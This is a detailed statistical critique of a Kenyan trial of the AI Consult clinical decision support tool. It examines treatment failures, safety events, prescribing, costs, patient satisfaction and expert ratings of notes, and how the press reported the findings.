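The last row of the table comes from a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions about which effects are plausible. The researchers deliberately kept these assumptions vague. If the model and its assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies within the interval shown, called a credible interval.

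In this model, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. These estimates are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than 14 heads in 16 tosses of a coin, where a fair coin would do at least that well only about twice in a thousand attempts. Agweyu and colleagues estimated all the clinics together, using a model that draws each clinic's estimate towards the network average, most of all where there is little data. If that average favours the tool, most of the clinics' estimates will tend to favour it too. Kawangware, for example, had only 24 control patients, who at a failure rate of 2% would be expected to have about half a treatment failure between them, so its estimate must come largely from the other 15 clinics.

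The researchers also describe the variation in effect between clinics as low. They estimate the standard deviation of the log odds ratio across clinics at 0.22, which would put the true odds ratio between about 0.5 and 1.2 at nearly all clinics. But the credible interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.01 to 0.67. At the upper end, the odds ratios could range from 0.2, a very large benefit, to 2.8, a serious harm. The trial had too few treatment failures to tell whether AI Consult works equally well at every clinic.

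The subgroup comparisons have the same problem. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect differed between children and adults, weekdays and weekends, day and night, or patients with and without one of the conditions the trial followed closely, such as high blood pressure. But only 356 patients came at night and 561 at a weekend. At the trial's overall rate, about seven treatment failures would have occurred at night and 12 at weekends, split between the trial's two groups. If the tool had helped twice as much at night, when clinicians are tired and have fewer colleagues to ask, this comparison would almost certainly have missed it. The comparison of 3,553 children with 5,794 adults is more informative, but it could still miss a moderate difference.

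### In patients per thousand

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that there were five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a credible interval from 13 fewer to one more. At that rate, clinicians would have to use the tool in about 200 visits to prevent one treatment failure. If trial patients were typical, this estimate would mean about five fewer treatment failures a day across Penda's whole network.

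The reduction of 13 per 1,000 is larger than the main odds ratio suggests. Applied to the control group's 2.0% failure rate, an odds ratio of 0.55 means nine fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and 1.08 means about two more. The Bayesian model that the researchers used to calculate the risk difference may have put the failure rate without the tool somewhat above 2.0%. This would be expected if the AI group contained more patients from clinics where treatment failure was common, because the control group's rate would then be too low to represent all the trial's patients.

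### What the confidence interval rules out

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.495. The lower end of the main interval is 0.55, just above that, so a halving is not reasonably compatible with the data. In the two other adjusted analyses, the interval reaches 0.50, which is practically a halving.

Odds ratios from 0.55 to 1.08 are compatible with the main analysis. Values near 0.77 fit the data best, and the fit worsens gradually towards both ends of the range. An odds ratio of 0.60 would mean that the tool prevents about two in five treatment failures, a very good result for a program that runs in the background. At 0.95, the benefit would be too small for anyone at a clinic to notice, and at 1.08 the tool would cause one additional treatment failure for every 12 or 13 that would occur without it.

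The trial had so few treatment failures that it could have reached statistical significance only with an adjusted odds ratio of about 0.71 or lower. Even if the tool truly reduced treatment failures by a fifth, the result would usually not have been statistically significant. The P value of 0.13 does not mean there is a 13% chance that the tool does not work.

The probability that the tool helps depends on what a reader believed before the trial. Someone who had no opinion about the effect would now put the chance of at least some reduction in treatment failure at about 94%. A sceptic might have expected no effect and been 95% sure that the odds ratio was between 0.68 and 1.48. After the trial, the sceptic's best guess would be an odds ratio of 0.86, with about an 88% chance of some reduction. Both calculations take the adjusted estimate at face value, so a reader who doubts the adjustment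 should be less confident than either of these people.

This is modest evidence in AI Consult's favour, too weak to justify telling patients that the tool prevents treatment failures. It also does not support the claim that the tool makes no difference.

### "2.2% vs 2.0%" and "23% decrease"

The University of Birmingham's press release reported no statistically significant difference in treatment failure and gave the figures "2.2% vs 2.0%", with the AI group first. The clinicians' medical reference service epocrates printed the same percentages. Neither mentioned the adjusted odds ratio, so an attentive reader would conclude that the tool had, if anything, done slightly worse.

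Four weeks after the press release, the NPR story on Michigan Public's site described "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio. The story left out the raw percentages, so few listeners would guess that more patients in the AI group than in the control group had a treatment failure. The story also said the study "did not find evidence of improved outcomes", which is slightly too strong because the study did find weak evidence of improvement.

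Both versions are accurate, but the adjusted figure is the better single number because it accounts for differences between clinics. Still, a percentage without an interval suggests more certainty than the trial provides. The NPR story could have said that about 2% of patients in each group had a treatment failure, and that after adjusting for differences between clinics, the result is consistent with anything from a reduction of nearly half to a slight increase.

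By September, Pkhakadze (2026) had announced in the headline of *Takeaway*, a brief for the news site of the Georgian Medical Journal, that AI-assisted decision support "Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care". A non-significant result cannot show this, but the wording of the trial article may have encouraged the claim. In the abstract, which is all that many people read, Agweyu and colleagues write that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", although they add that any benefit is probably modest. They are more careful in the discussion, where they explain that large effects are unlikely but smaller ones remain possible.

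### Were treatment failures rarer than expected?

The control group's rate matched the one Agweyu and colleagues had assumed. The trial recorded 196 treatment failures in total, more than their plan implied, although they remarked that events were rarer than expected. With the 4,050 patients per group they planned to have after losses, there would have been about 122 treatment failures if the tool had halved the rate and 162 if it had made no difference.

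Mateen told NPR that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care", but planning the trial around a hoped-for halving was the bigger problem. An odds ratio of 0.77 implies a fall from 2.0% to about 1.55%. The formula behind the original plan gives roughly 40,000 patients for a fall of that size, more than four times as many as the researchers analysed. The true effect may well be smaller, which would require even more patients.

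In the same Michigan Public story, Mateen says that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By the same formula, a trial of that size could detect a one-eighth reduction in treatment failures, from 2.0% to 1.75%. The 139,000 figure may refer to a different outcome, since according to the trial article, more than 100,000 patients would be needed to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

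## Hospital admissions and deaths

Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events, which in this trial means hospital admissions (27) and deaths (six). The reviewers concluded that AI Consult had caused none of them. The total number of treatment failures gives little idea of how often patients came to serious harm, because a death and a return visit for a lingering cough each count as one failure.

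### How the researchers found and reviewed the events

Patients are usually admitted somewhere other than a primary care clinic, so the researchers relied heavily on follow-up calls by assistants from outside Penda. A study physician reviewed each suspected event with the principal investigator, and the expert panel then made the final decision, including whether AI Consult had caused it.

The researchers had 48 hours after learning of a serious event to report it to PATH, the ethics committees and an independent data and safety monitoring board, and about a week to send a fuller account. The board's five members could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Their first review came after 1,000 patients had enrolled. At the trial's overall rate, three or four serious events would have occurred by then. The board could have spotted an alarming individual case, but would have had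 far too few events to compare the groups.

### What a case review can miss

A reviewer can trace some kinds of harm to the tool's advice, such as a severe reaction to a drug that the tool recommended and the clinician prescribed.

Some harm from AI Consult can't be detected by reviewing individual cases. Suppose the tool shows a green tick for a child with early pneumonia. The clinician, who might otherwise have counted the child's breaths again, sends the family home, and two days later the child is in hospital. A reviewer would see a missed pneumonia, which also happens in clinics without AI, and couldn't tell from the file whether the clinician would have looked harder without the tick. Researchers can detect this kind of harm only by comparing many patients with and without the tool.

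The article also leaves unclear what the panel members saw when they decided whether the tool had caused a serious event. They did not see the tool's advice when they classified treatment failures. They could hardly have judged its role in an admission without that advice, but seeing it would have revealed that the patient was in the AI group.

Good care can also lead to a hospital admission. According to Michigan Public, the baby whose heart defect Vyonne Njeri caught may need surgery. If a trial patient like him had the operation within two weeks, it would count as a serious adverse event in the AI group, even though a missed defect would not have counted. A tool that helped clinicians recognize dangerous illness might therefore raise admissions at first.

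### Fourteen patients against 17

After the trial, the researchers compared how many patients in each group had been admitted to hospital or had died within 14 days. Fourteen patients in the AI group (0.3%) and 17 in the control group (0.4%) had. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94, P = 0.60).

The ratio is the same as the one for treatment failure, but it adds little support to that result, because some of the same patients probably contribute to both and chance could easily produce a reduction of three patients. The unadjusted odds ratio is 0.82, and treating all patients as independent gives an interval from 0.40 to 1.66. The published interval, which allows for clustering, is wider.

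In the control group, about 3.7 patients per 1,000 were admitted or died. Applying the published interval to that rate gives a range from 2.6 fewer patients per 1,000 to 3.4 more with the tool. If trial patients were typical of Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits, the data are compatible with the tool preventing two or three admissions or deaths a day across the network, or causing three or four.

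The 14 and 17 patients add up to 31, two short of the 33 events. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the difference in the article or its supplementary tables. Two patients may have been admitted and later died, so that each counted as two events. The two missing events may instead have happened after day 14, since the comparison stops there and the total covers the whole study. They could also have happened to patients whom the researchers left out of the main analysis. The study's public repository holds a complete, anonymized list of events, which should settle the question. The answer would barely change the comparison, which would become 16 against 17 if both events belonged to the AI group and 14 against 19 if both belonged to the control group.

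The patients lost to follow-up, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group, matter more. If one in ten of them had been admitted or had died, each group would have about 20 admissions or deaths. That is an extreme assumption, roughly 30 times the rate among the other patients, but the groups differ by only three, so a few unrecorded admissions or deaths in the AI group could erase the difference.

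### "Was safe"

Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance "was safe". In the discussion, however, they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events, and that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". They add that uncertainty remains because they had not set out a non-inferiority test or another safety framework in advance.

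The discussion's wording is right, and the abstract should have used it. The reviewers found no safety signal, meaning no pattern of events that pointed to harm. That is reassuring only to the extent that they were likely to see a signal if the harm was real. If AI Consult had raised admissions and deaths by half, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant increase, even if each patient's outcome was independent of the others.

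The finding that the tool caused none of the events has a similar limit. When none of *n* patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or about one in 1,600 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. At 1,000 visits a day, a harm that common would affect four or five people a week. The true rate may well be zero, but it could also be higher than one in 1,600 if the panel missed any cases.

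Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who studies AI in healthcare and had no part in the trial, told Michigan Public he worries that new AI systems could give bad advice that leads to grave errors. He warned that even approved AI can do harm, "so oversight has to stay active". The trial does not rule out such errors. The panel rated about 4% of the red alerts it reviewed as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a very rare disaster could easily not have occurred among fewer than 5,000 patients.

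AI Consult did not need the approval Okumu mentions in Kenya, because the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices there, decided that the tool was outside its remit. The ethics committee, the county and national authorities that authorized the research, and the safety board oversaw the trial.

In the earlier study of AI Consult's rollout, clinicians might have saved two patients who died if they had followed the tool's alerts, iAfrica reported.

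The University of Birmingham's press release repeated the abstract's account. It described the tool as safe in its first sentence and reported "no evidence of harm", although Bilal Mateen said more cautiously in the same release that the tool "appears safe". Safety was one of the trial's stated questions from the start, and in March 2025 PATH hoped to learn whether the tool "can safely support health care workers". The trial answers this question fairly well for common, mild problems, but not for hospital admissions and deaths.

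### What a non-inferiority test would have required

An ordinary trial tests the assumption that two treatments are equally good, and a small one will probably find no evidence against it. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by at least a certain amount, which the data have to rule out.

Before enrolling anyone, the researchers would have had to choose that amount, called the margin, which is the largest increase in harm they would accept in exchange for the tool's other advantages. For example, they might have decided that admissions and deaths must not rise by 25% or more. At the end of the trial, they could have called the tool non-inferior on that outcome if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.25.

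The upper end of the interval is 1.94, so AI Consult would have passed only if the researchers had set a margin that allowed nearly twice as many admissions and deaths. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to agree to that. The researchers also could not choose a margin now, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick one that it satisfies.

AI Consult would have passed the same test on treatment failure. The upper end of the adjusted interval is 1.08, which is within both a 25% margin and a 10% one. This is the best evidence in the trial that AI Consult does not make ordinary care noticeably worse, but it depends on the adjustment for clinics and clinicians. The unadjusted interval reaches 1.43, which would have failed at either margin.

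### The larger trial that did not happen

The researchers considered extending the trial to look for an effect on admissions and deaths. After the safety board's first meeting, PATH hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how much larger the trial would need to be with "serious adverse event reduction" as a second primary outcome. They ran simulations using the initial results and concluded that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues date this advice to 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment ended. They and the other parties involved decided against an extension because of the logistics and resources required.

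That was a sensible decision. The trial enrolled about 113 patients a day, so reaching 100,000 would have taken nearly two and a half years and at least 200,000 follow-up calls, and the model would have been badly out of date by the end. Adding a main outcome after looking at early results would also have given readers reason to suspect that the researchers chose it because it looked promising.

Mateen's figure of about 139,000 people, which Michigan Public printed straight after a remark about treatment failures, almost certainly refers to admissions and deaths.

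The formula behind the trial's original sample size shows why. Suppose the tool cuts admissions and deaths by 23%, from the control group's 0.365% to 0.281%. For 80% power, the number of patients needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00365 × 0.99635 + 0.00281 × 0.99719) ÷ (0.00365 − 0.00281)² ≈ 71,500

That makes about 143,000 in total, close to Mateen's figure of 139,000. The same cut in treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.54%, would need about 26,000. No published source states which outcome Mateen's figure was for, but the match is too close to be a coincidence, particularly as Das and Watson's task was to work out how large a trial of serious adverse events should be.

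The table gives the totals for several possible goals, assuming that patients are independent and, in the second row, that the tool makes no difference.

| Goal | Rate without the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 23% cut in admissions and deaths | 0.365% | 143,000 |
| Rule out a 25% rise in admissions and deaths | 0.365% | 137,000 |
| Detect a 23% cut in deaths alone | 0.062% | 850,000 |
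| Detect a 23% cut in treatment failure | 2.0% | 26,000 |

Clustering raises these numbers. The design effect of 1.5 in the trial's plan would raise the 26,000 patients in the last row to about 39,000, close to the 40,000 calculated earlier from the odds ratio. The increase for the other three rows is uncertain because patients of the same clinician may resemble each other less in rare events than in return visits.

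The trial also had too few clinicians. A design effect of 1.5 assumes about 90 patients per clinician, so 39,000 patients would require about 430 clinicians, and the trial had 103. Keeping the same clinicians in the trial for longer would not have solved this. If one clinician's patients are as alike as the plan assumed, then however many patients 103 clinicians treat, they cannot provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients would, which is too few even for treatment failure.

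Determining whether AI Consult affects hospital admissions and deaths would take many more clinicians than Penda employed in this trial. Several clinic networks could run one trial together, or researchers running separate trials could agree in advance to count these events the same way and pool their data. With either approach, they could also set a safety margin before the first patient enrols.

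## Prescribing, chronic disease, cost and patient satisfaction

Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare for a useful comparison, but clinicians frequently make decisions about antibiotics, tests and blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues compared these decisions in the two groups and found no clear improvement with AI Consult. Spending on antibiotics was slightly lower in the AI group, and patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

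PATH's summary of the plan names high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition in young children as common conditions that often go untreated or misdiagnosed. A rise in diagnoses of these conditions would have been an encouraging sign, because it could suggest benefits that a 14-day follow-up would miss.

### Prescriptions and diagnoses

The odds ratios in this table come from the same kind of model as the main result, with terms for clinics and clinicians.

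| Outcome | AI group | Control group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on antibiotics, patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Antimalarial given after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension, adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
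| Treatment started for new hypertension | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| At risk of type 2 diabetes, adults | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Diabetes test, those at risk | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |
| Treatment started for diabetes | 24 of 32 (75%) | 25 of 33 (76%) | 0.80 (0.01 to 59.3) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed, children under five | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
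| Referral to a nutritionist, children under five | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

Some of these groups are small. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, but the antibiotic comparison covers only the 315 with a temperature of at least 38.0 °C. With so few patients, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if correct decisions rose from 46% to about 62%, even if patients were independent of one another. The interval for diabetes treatment, from 0.01 to 59.3, is so wide that the comparison is uninformative.

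Clinicians in both groups prescribed antibiotics to most patients with fever, 110 of 145 (76%) in the AI group and 135 of 170 (79%) in the control group. By the published counts, an antibiotic was appropriate for only 29 patients in the AI group and 48 in the control group, so at least 168 of the 245 prescriptions, or about seven in ten, went to patients who did not need them. AI Consult apparently did little to reduce this overprescribing. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained, or the subgroup too small to show a change.

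"Correct" here seems to mean only that giving or withholding an antibiotic was the right decision, whatever the drug or dose. In the control group, 35 feverish patients received no antibiotic, so at least 44 of the 79 correct decisions were prescriptions. Yet only 34 control patients received an antibiotic that was both appropriate and well chosen. Among patients who needed an antibiotic, the prescription was of poor quality or unsafe for 5 of 29 in the AI group and 14 of 48 in the control group. If all of these prescriptions were counted as correct decisions, excluding them would make the rate of fully correct treatment 39% with AI Consult and 38% without it.

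The hypertension result is more reliable because it includes nearly all the adults. A large improvement in detection is unlikely, since even at the upper end of the interval, AI Consult would have raised new diagnoses only from 5.5% to 5.9%. Fewer diagnoses are not necessarily worse, because one high reading in a patient who is ill or in pain does not establish hypertension. Most newly diagnosed patients in both groups did not start treatment. Some may have started later, as Penda runs a separate programme for patients with high blood pressure.

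A missing arm measurement, which is used to screen for malnutrition, can trigger a yellow alert for a young child. If the table counts only children who were measured, they were 12% of under-fives in the AI group (130 children) and 11% in the control group (120 children), so the alert can't have prompted many extra measurements.

Six of the nine estimates are slightly against AI Consult, two are slightly in its favour, and the one for diabetes risk could be interpreted either way. None of the other eight is statistically significant, and together they do not suggest harm. But the expert panel rated the AI group's treatment plans more highly, so one might have expected some of that advantage to appear in these estimates.

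### The difference in diabetes risk

The only significant difference in the table is in the share of adults counted as at risk of type 2 diabetes, which was 50% in the AI group and 54% in the control group (P = 0.023). The article does not define "at risk". A clinician can hardly change a patient's risk during one visit, so any effect of the tool must have been on what clinicians recorded.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult helped identify people who already had diabetes. These patients would have moved from "at risk" to "known diabetes", which might also prevent some unnecessary screening.

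The denominators for the percentage at risk almost exactly match the number of adults in the main analysis (2,902 in the AI group and 2,892 in the control group), so the researchers apparently did not remove people with known diabetes. Moving a patient into the known-diabetes category would therefore lower that percentage.

However, this explanation would require clinicians with AI Consult to have recognized many more people with existing diabetes than colleagues without it, about 90 to 135 more. At the control group's rate, about 1,582 adults in the AI group would have been at risk, 135 more than the actual number. The adjusted odds ratio implies a smaller shortfall of about 90.

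This number of additional people with known diabetes seems too high compared with the hypertension figures. The hypertension denominators are smaller than the number of adults by 103 in the AI group and 109 in the control group, presumably because those people had already been diagnosed with hypertension. Diabetes is usually less common than hypertension, so it would be surprising if the tool had uncovered about as many *additional* people with known diabetes as there were people with known hypertension in the whole group.

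The reported diagnoses don't support the explanation either. The AI group had 32 patients with diagnosed diabetes and the control group had 33. If those numbers include existing cases, the AI group did not have more patients with diabetes. If they include only new cases, the article does not report the existing ones, and a count of them in each group would show whether the explanation is right.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The researchers did not correct their P values for the number of comparisons. If AI Consult affected none of nine independent outcomes, the probability of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, which gives 0.0056. The P value of 0.023 is well above that.

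The low rate of testing matters more for patients. Only 166 of the 3,025 at-risk adults had a diabetes test, and the tool did not noticeably increase that number. If 2% of the others had diabetes, clinicians missed about 57 cases, nearly as many as the 65 diagnoses in the table. Recommending a test for half of all adults would soon annoy clinicians and patients, so Penda would need to decide which at-risk adults to test first.

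### Antibiotic spending and the cost of the model

Average spending on antibiotics was US$3.71 per patient in the AI group and $3.85 in the control group. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that spending was $0.15 lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.25). Running the model cost $0.04 per patient, which they calculated from the amount of text it processed and OpenAI's price. Clinicians in the rollout study received seven or eight responses per visit, so each response costs roughly half a cent.

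The antibiotic saving exceeds the cost of the model by 11 cents per patient. Across the 400,000 visits a year that Korom and colleagues give for Penda, that would be $44,000. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the saving only just covers the model's cost.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and cost is not among the aims in PATH's summary of the plan. They compared spending on several categories of medicine, found it similar in almost all of them, and singled out antibiotics. The interval is far enough from zero that chance is not the obvious explanation, but another trial should confirm the result before anyone uses it to set a budget.

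The cost figure of four cents is also incomplete, because it excludes the record system, the work of building and maintaining AI Consult, and staff training. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, interviewed Penda staff about the first version of the tool, and one clinician recalled more than three training sessions before it was introduced. For the rollout of the second version, Penda also appointed a clinician at each clinic to encourage colleagues, and coached people individually.

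Commercial use has no public price, so a buyer would have to negotiate one. A demonstration copy costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host. Spread over Penda's roughly 30,000 monthly visits, $500 is less than two cents per visit. For a single clinic of average size, it would be about 27 cents per visit, more than the whole antibiotic saving. The commercial price may be quite different, but a large network can bear fixed costs like these more easily than a single clinic can.

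The analysis covers medicines but not tests, although a blood test recommended by an alert adds to the bill. Penda pays for the model, but in the rollout study patients paid cash for about 44% of visits and insurers covered the rest. If the $0.15 saving reflects what the pharmacy charged, it goes to patients and insurers, and Penda loses some revenue.

Agweyu and colleagues call the result "a positive signal" but acknowledge that the full cost of ownership could change that assessment. NPR reported that the tool "cost 4 cents per patient". That figure covers only the model's text, and a health ministry would need to budget much more.

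### Lower spending without fewer prescriptions?

The finding of no change in antibiotic prescribing comes only from the 315 patients with a fever, while the spending analysis covers everyone in the trial. Clinicians with AI Consult may still have prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients without a fever, such as a child with ordinary diarrhoea.

The fall in spending of about 4% is compatible with the antibiotic results, even among feverish patients. Of those patients, 76% received an antibiotic with AI Consult and 79% without it, which is also a relative difference of about 4%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a real reduction of the same size across all patients would account for the entire saving.

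Clinicians may instead have chosen cheaper drugs or shorter courses. One clinician in the rollout study complained that AI Consult showed red alerts for injections even when the notes explained that the patient could not keep tablets down. If such alerts led clinicians to replace injections with tablets, spending could fall while the number of prescriptions stayed the same. Whether that switch is good for patients depends on whether they needed the injections.

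The University of Birmingham's press release attributes the lower spending to "more cost-conscious prescribing choices" and says overall prescribing rates were similar. The article supports neither statement, because it mentions cheaper antibiotics only as one possible explanation and reports prescribing rates only for patients with fever. A breakdown by drug, dose and route would show how clinicians' prescribing changed.

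### Consultation time

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half of consultations took 8 to 17 minutes with AI Consult and 7 to 17 minutes without it. The researchers describe visits in the AI group as slightly longer, and the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.031), with a confidence interval of zero to one minute. The difference can be significant even though the medians are identical because the test compares the whole range of times, and with more than 9,000 visits it can detect a very small shift.

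This test does not account for clustering, so its P value understates the uncertainty. In the rollout study, the median visit was more than three minutes longer with AI Consult, but there was no sign of a delay that large in the trial.

Even small delays cost money, since an extra half a minute per visit would add up to about eight hours of clinicians' time a day across Penda's network. If the tool lengthened each visit by a minute, the 11 cents per visit left after paying for the model would cover the extra time only if a clinician cost less than $6.60 an hour.

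### What patients thought of their visits

Research assistants who did not know which group each clinician was in interviewed some patients on the day of their visit. The results cover 826 patients, 415 in the AI group and 411 in the control group. These patients rated how thorough the consultation was, how well it addressed their concerns, how clearly the clinician explained the next steps and how likely they were to recommend the clinic. The median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the adjusted odds ratio for high satisfaction was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.49). The length of the visit was "just right" for 95% of patients.

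Patients never see AI Consult, so they could notice it only through the clinician's behaviour. They might have thought a clinician seemed distracted if they kept turning to the screen, or thorough if they asked more questions. The survey suggests that neither happened often enough to affect patients' opinions much, but it could have missed a modest change. If 80% of control patients were highly satisfied, the interval would be consistent with 74% to 86% in the AI Consult group. At least three-quarters of patients gave a score of 4 or 5, which also left little room for improvement.

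Patient satisfaction is a poor guide to whether treatment was appropriate. In an unplanned analysis of the rollout data, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Some patients apparently want a medicine whether or not they need it. A tool that persuaded clinicians to withhold more antibiotics could therefore improve care while making patients less satisfied. The trial barely tested this because most patients with fever in both groups went home with an antibiotic.

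A rise in satisfaction can also mislead when there is no control group. One clinician interviewed by Obong'o and colleagues credited the first version of AI Consult with better scores on a standard question about recommending the clinic. The three-month average had risen from about 74 to 77 during 2024, but the monthly score jumped from 70 in June to 80 in July, so the three-point rise may be ordinary variation. The trial found no difference in patient satisfaction between clinicians with and without the later version.

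In the University of Birmingham's press release, Alastair Denniston said that AI can fit into clinical work "without undermining patient trust". The survey is weak evidence for this claim. The researchers do not list trust in AI among its topics, and patients who strongly objected to an AI tool could have declined to join the trial when they learned about it during the consent process.

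## Expert ratings of the clinicians' notes

The trial's clearest result in favour of AI Consult came from the expert ratings of clinicians' notes. Agweyu and colleagues found that the expert panel, which reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits, rated the AI group's notes higher on all three statements it considered.

| Statement | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded diagnosis was appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
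| The documentation was comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| The recorded treatment plan was appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

Here a ratio above 1 favours the tool because it means higher ratings. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, since each P value is below 0.001 and would remain significant after correction for all 13 of the trial's secondary comparisons.

### Odds ratios on a rating scale

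For each statement, panel members chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers analysed ordered answers like these with a proportional-odds model, which looks at the odds of a rating at or above each step of the scale. The model assumes that the tool multiplies those odds by the same number at every step. For the diagnosis, that number is 1.74. The control group's percentages in this example are invented:

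| Rating of the diagnosis | Control group | Control odds | Odds × 1.74 | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 30% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Agree or higher | 80% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 87% |
| Neutral or higher | 90% | 9.0 | 15.7 | 94% |
| Disagree or higher | 97% | 32.3 | 56.3 | 98% |

In the example, an odds ratio of 1.74 corresponds to a rise from 80% to 87% in the share of diagnoses that the panel accepts, and the confidence interval allows anything from 84% to 90%. The ratio therefore does not mean that clinicians with the tool were 74% more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis. The text of the trial article gives no percentages for the real ratings, but the researchers plan to release the raw scores with their other data.

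If AI Consult improved poor notes without making good ones excellent, the odds ratio would differ between steps of the rating scale, and 1.74 would be a kind of average. Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether they checked this.

The three ratios are also suspiciously similar. A physician impressed by a thorough note may rate its diagnosis and treatment plan more generously, so the three results are probably not fully independent.

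### How the researchers chose the notes, and what the panel knew

The 2,000 visits are about a fifth of those in the main analysis. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain in the article how they chose these visits. A random draw from each group would make the comparison fair, and readers can check the public protocol to see whether one was planned.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and the article does not state whether any of those visits were among the 2,000. If the researchers used the red-alert visits as the AI half of the sample, they compared visits in which the tool found a critical concern with ordinary control visits. This could bias the result in either direction, because the red-alert notes probably started out worse but also gave the tool more to correct.

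Overlap could also have revealed the groups to the panel, because a physician who had already judged the red alert from a visit would know that the clinician had AI Consult. The University of Birmingham said in a press release that the panel did not know whether clinicians had used AI. In the trial article, the researchers describe hiding the clinician's group only for the decisions about treatment failure.

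Even without a label, the wording of a note can reveal that the clinician used the tool. Abaluck and colleagues checked for this in their Nigerian study, where physicians rated two versions of each care plan and then guessed which one the health worker had revised with AI. Those who guessed were right 58% of the time, slightly better than chance. They were also 3.8 percentage points less likely to report an error in the version they believed was AI-assisted.

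That leak had little effect in Nigeria because the guesses were often wrong. Adjusting for the guesses changed the estimated reduction in plans with an error from 0.9 to 0.4 percentage points. In Kenya, copied passages could have made the AI group's notes easier to recognize, but favouritism would have to be much stronger than in Nigeria to explain the whole difference in ratings.

### From a better note to better health

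*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a 1966 article by the physician Avedis Donabedian, distinguishes the process of care (what clinicians do) from its outcome (what happens to patients' health). Agweyu and colleagues cite it when they argue that improving the process may eventually improve health. A note only records what the clinician did, so it is further removed from patients' health than the care itself.

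A note can deserve a higher rating even though the care was the same. For example, two clinicians might each listen to a coughing child's chest, hear nothing unusual and tell the mother to come back if the breathing gets faster. One writes "cough 3 days, cold, paracetamol". The other writes the same, but then sees a yellow alert about missing details and adds the examination and the advice.

Clinicians in the AI group could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record. A note might therefore list warning signs that nobody had explained to the mother, and the panel had no way to tell. The panel could judge whether a diagnosis fit the written findings, but not whether those findings were true or complete.

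Copying is a better explanation for the completeness rating than for the treatment plan rating, because clinicians order medicines through the same record and a changed prescription is a real change in care. However, the trial found no clear improvement in the few prescribing decisions it compared. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how much text clinicians copied, but they plan to release the clinicians' entries with the tool's replies. Other researchers could then measure the overlap and check whether the AI group's notes still rate higher when they repeat little of the tool's wording.

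Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool's first version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Physicians compared notes from before and after the tool's advice in 1,469 visits to the same clinics. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. Of the 552 notes they did change, 79% had edits to the treatment plan and only 24% had edits to the history or examination. Clinicians therefore did more than fill gaps in the patient's history, at least with that version.

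The physicians in that evaluation also had safety concerns about 63% of the initial notes they rated totally inadequate, but only 14% of those they rated high quality. Good notes and safe care seem to go together. Part of this link exists because the physicians judged both from the same note, so a missing detail can both lower its quality rating and raise a safety concern.

Better treatment may do little to reduce treatment failures, because many of these illnesses clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. If the panel would accept 80% of treatment plans without AI Consult, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 87%. If an inappropriate plan also doubled a patient's risk of treatment failure, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%. Detecting that change would take more than 400,000 patients, according to the formula used to set the trial's sample size. The trial's adjusted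 estimate suggests a 23% reduction in treatment failures. For better plans alone to achieve that, an inappropriate plan would have to make treatment failure about ten times as likely.

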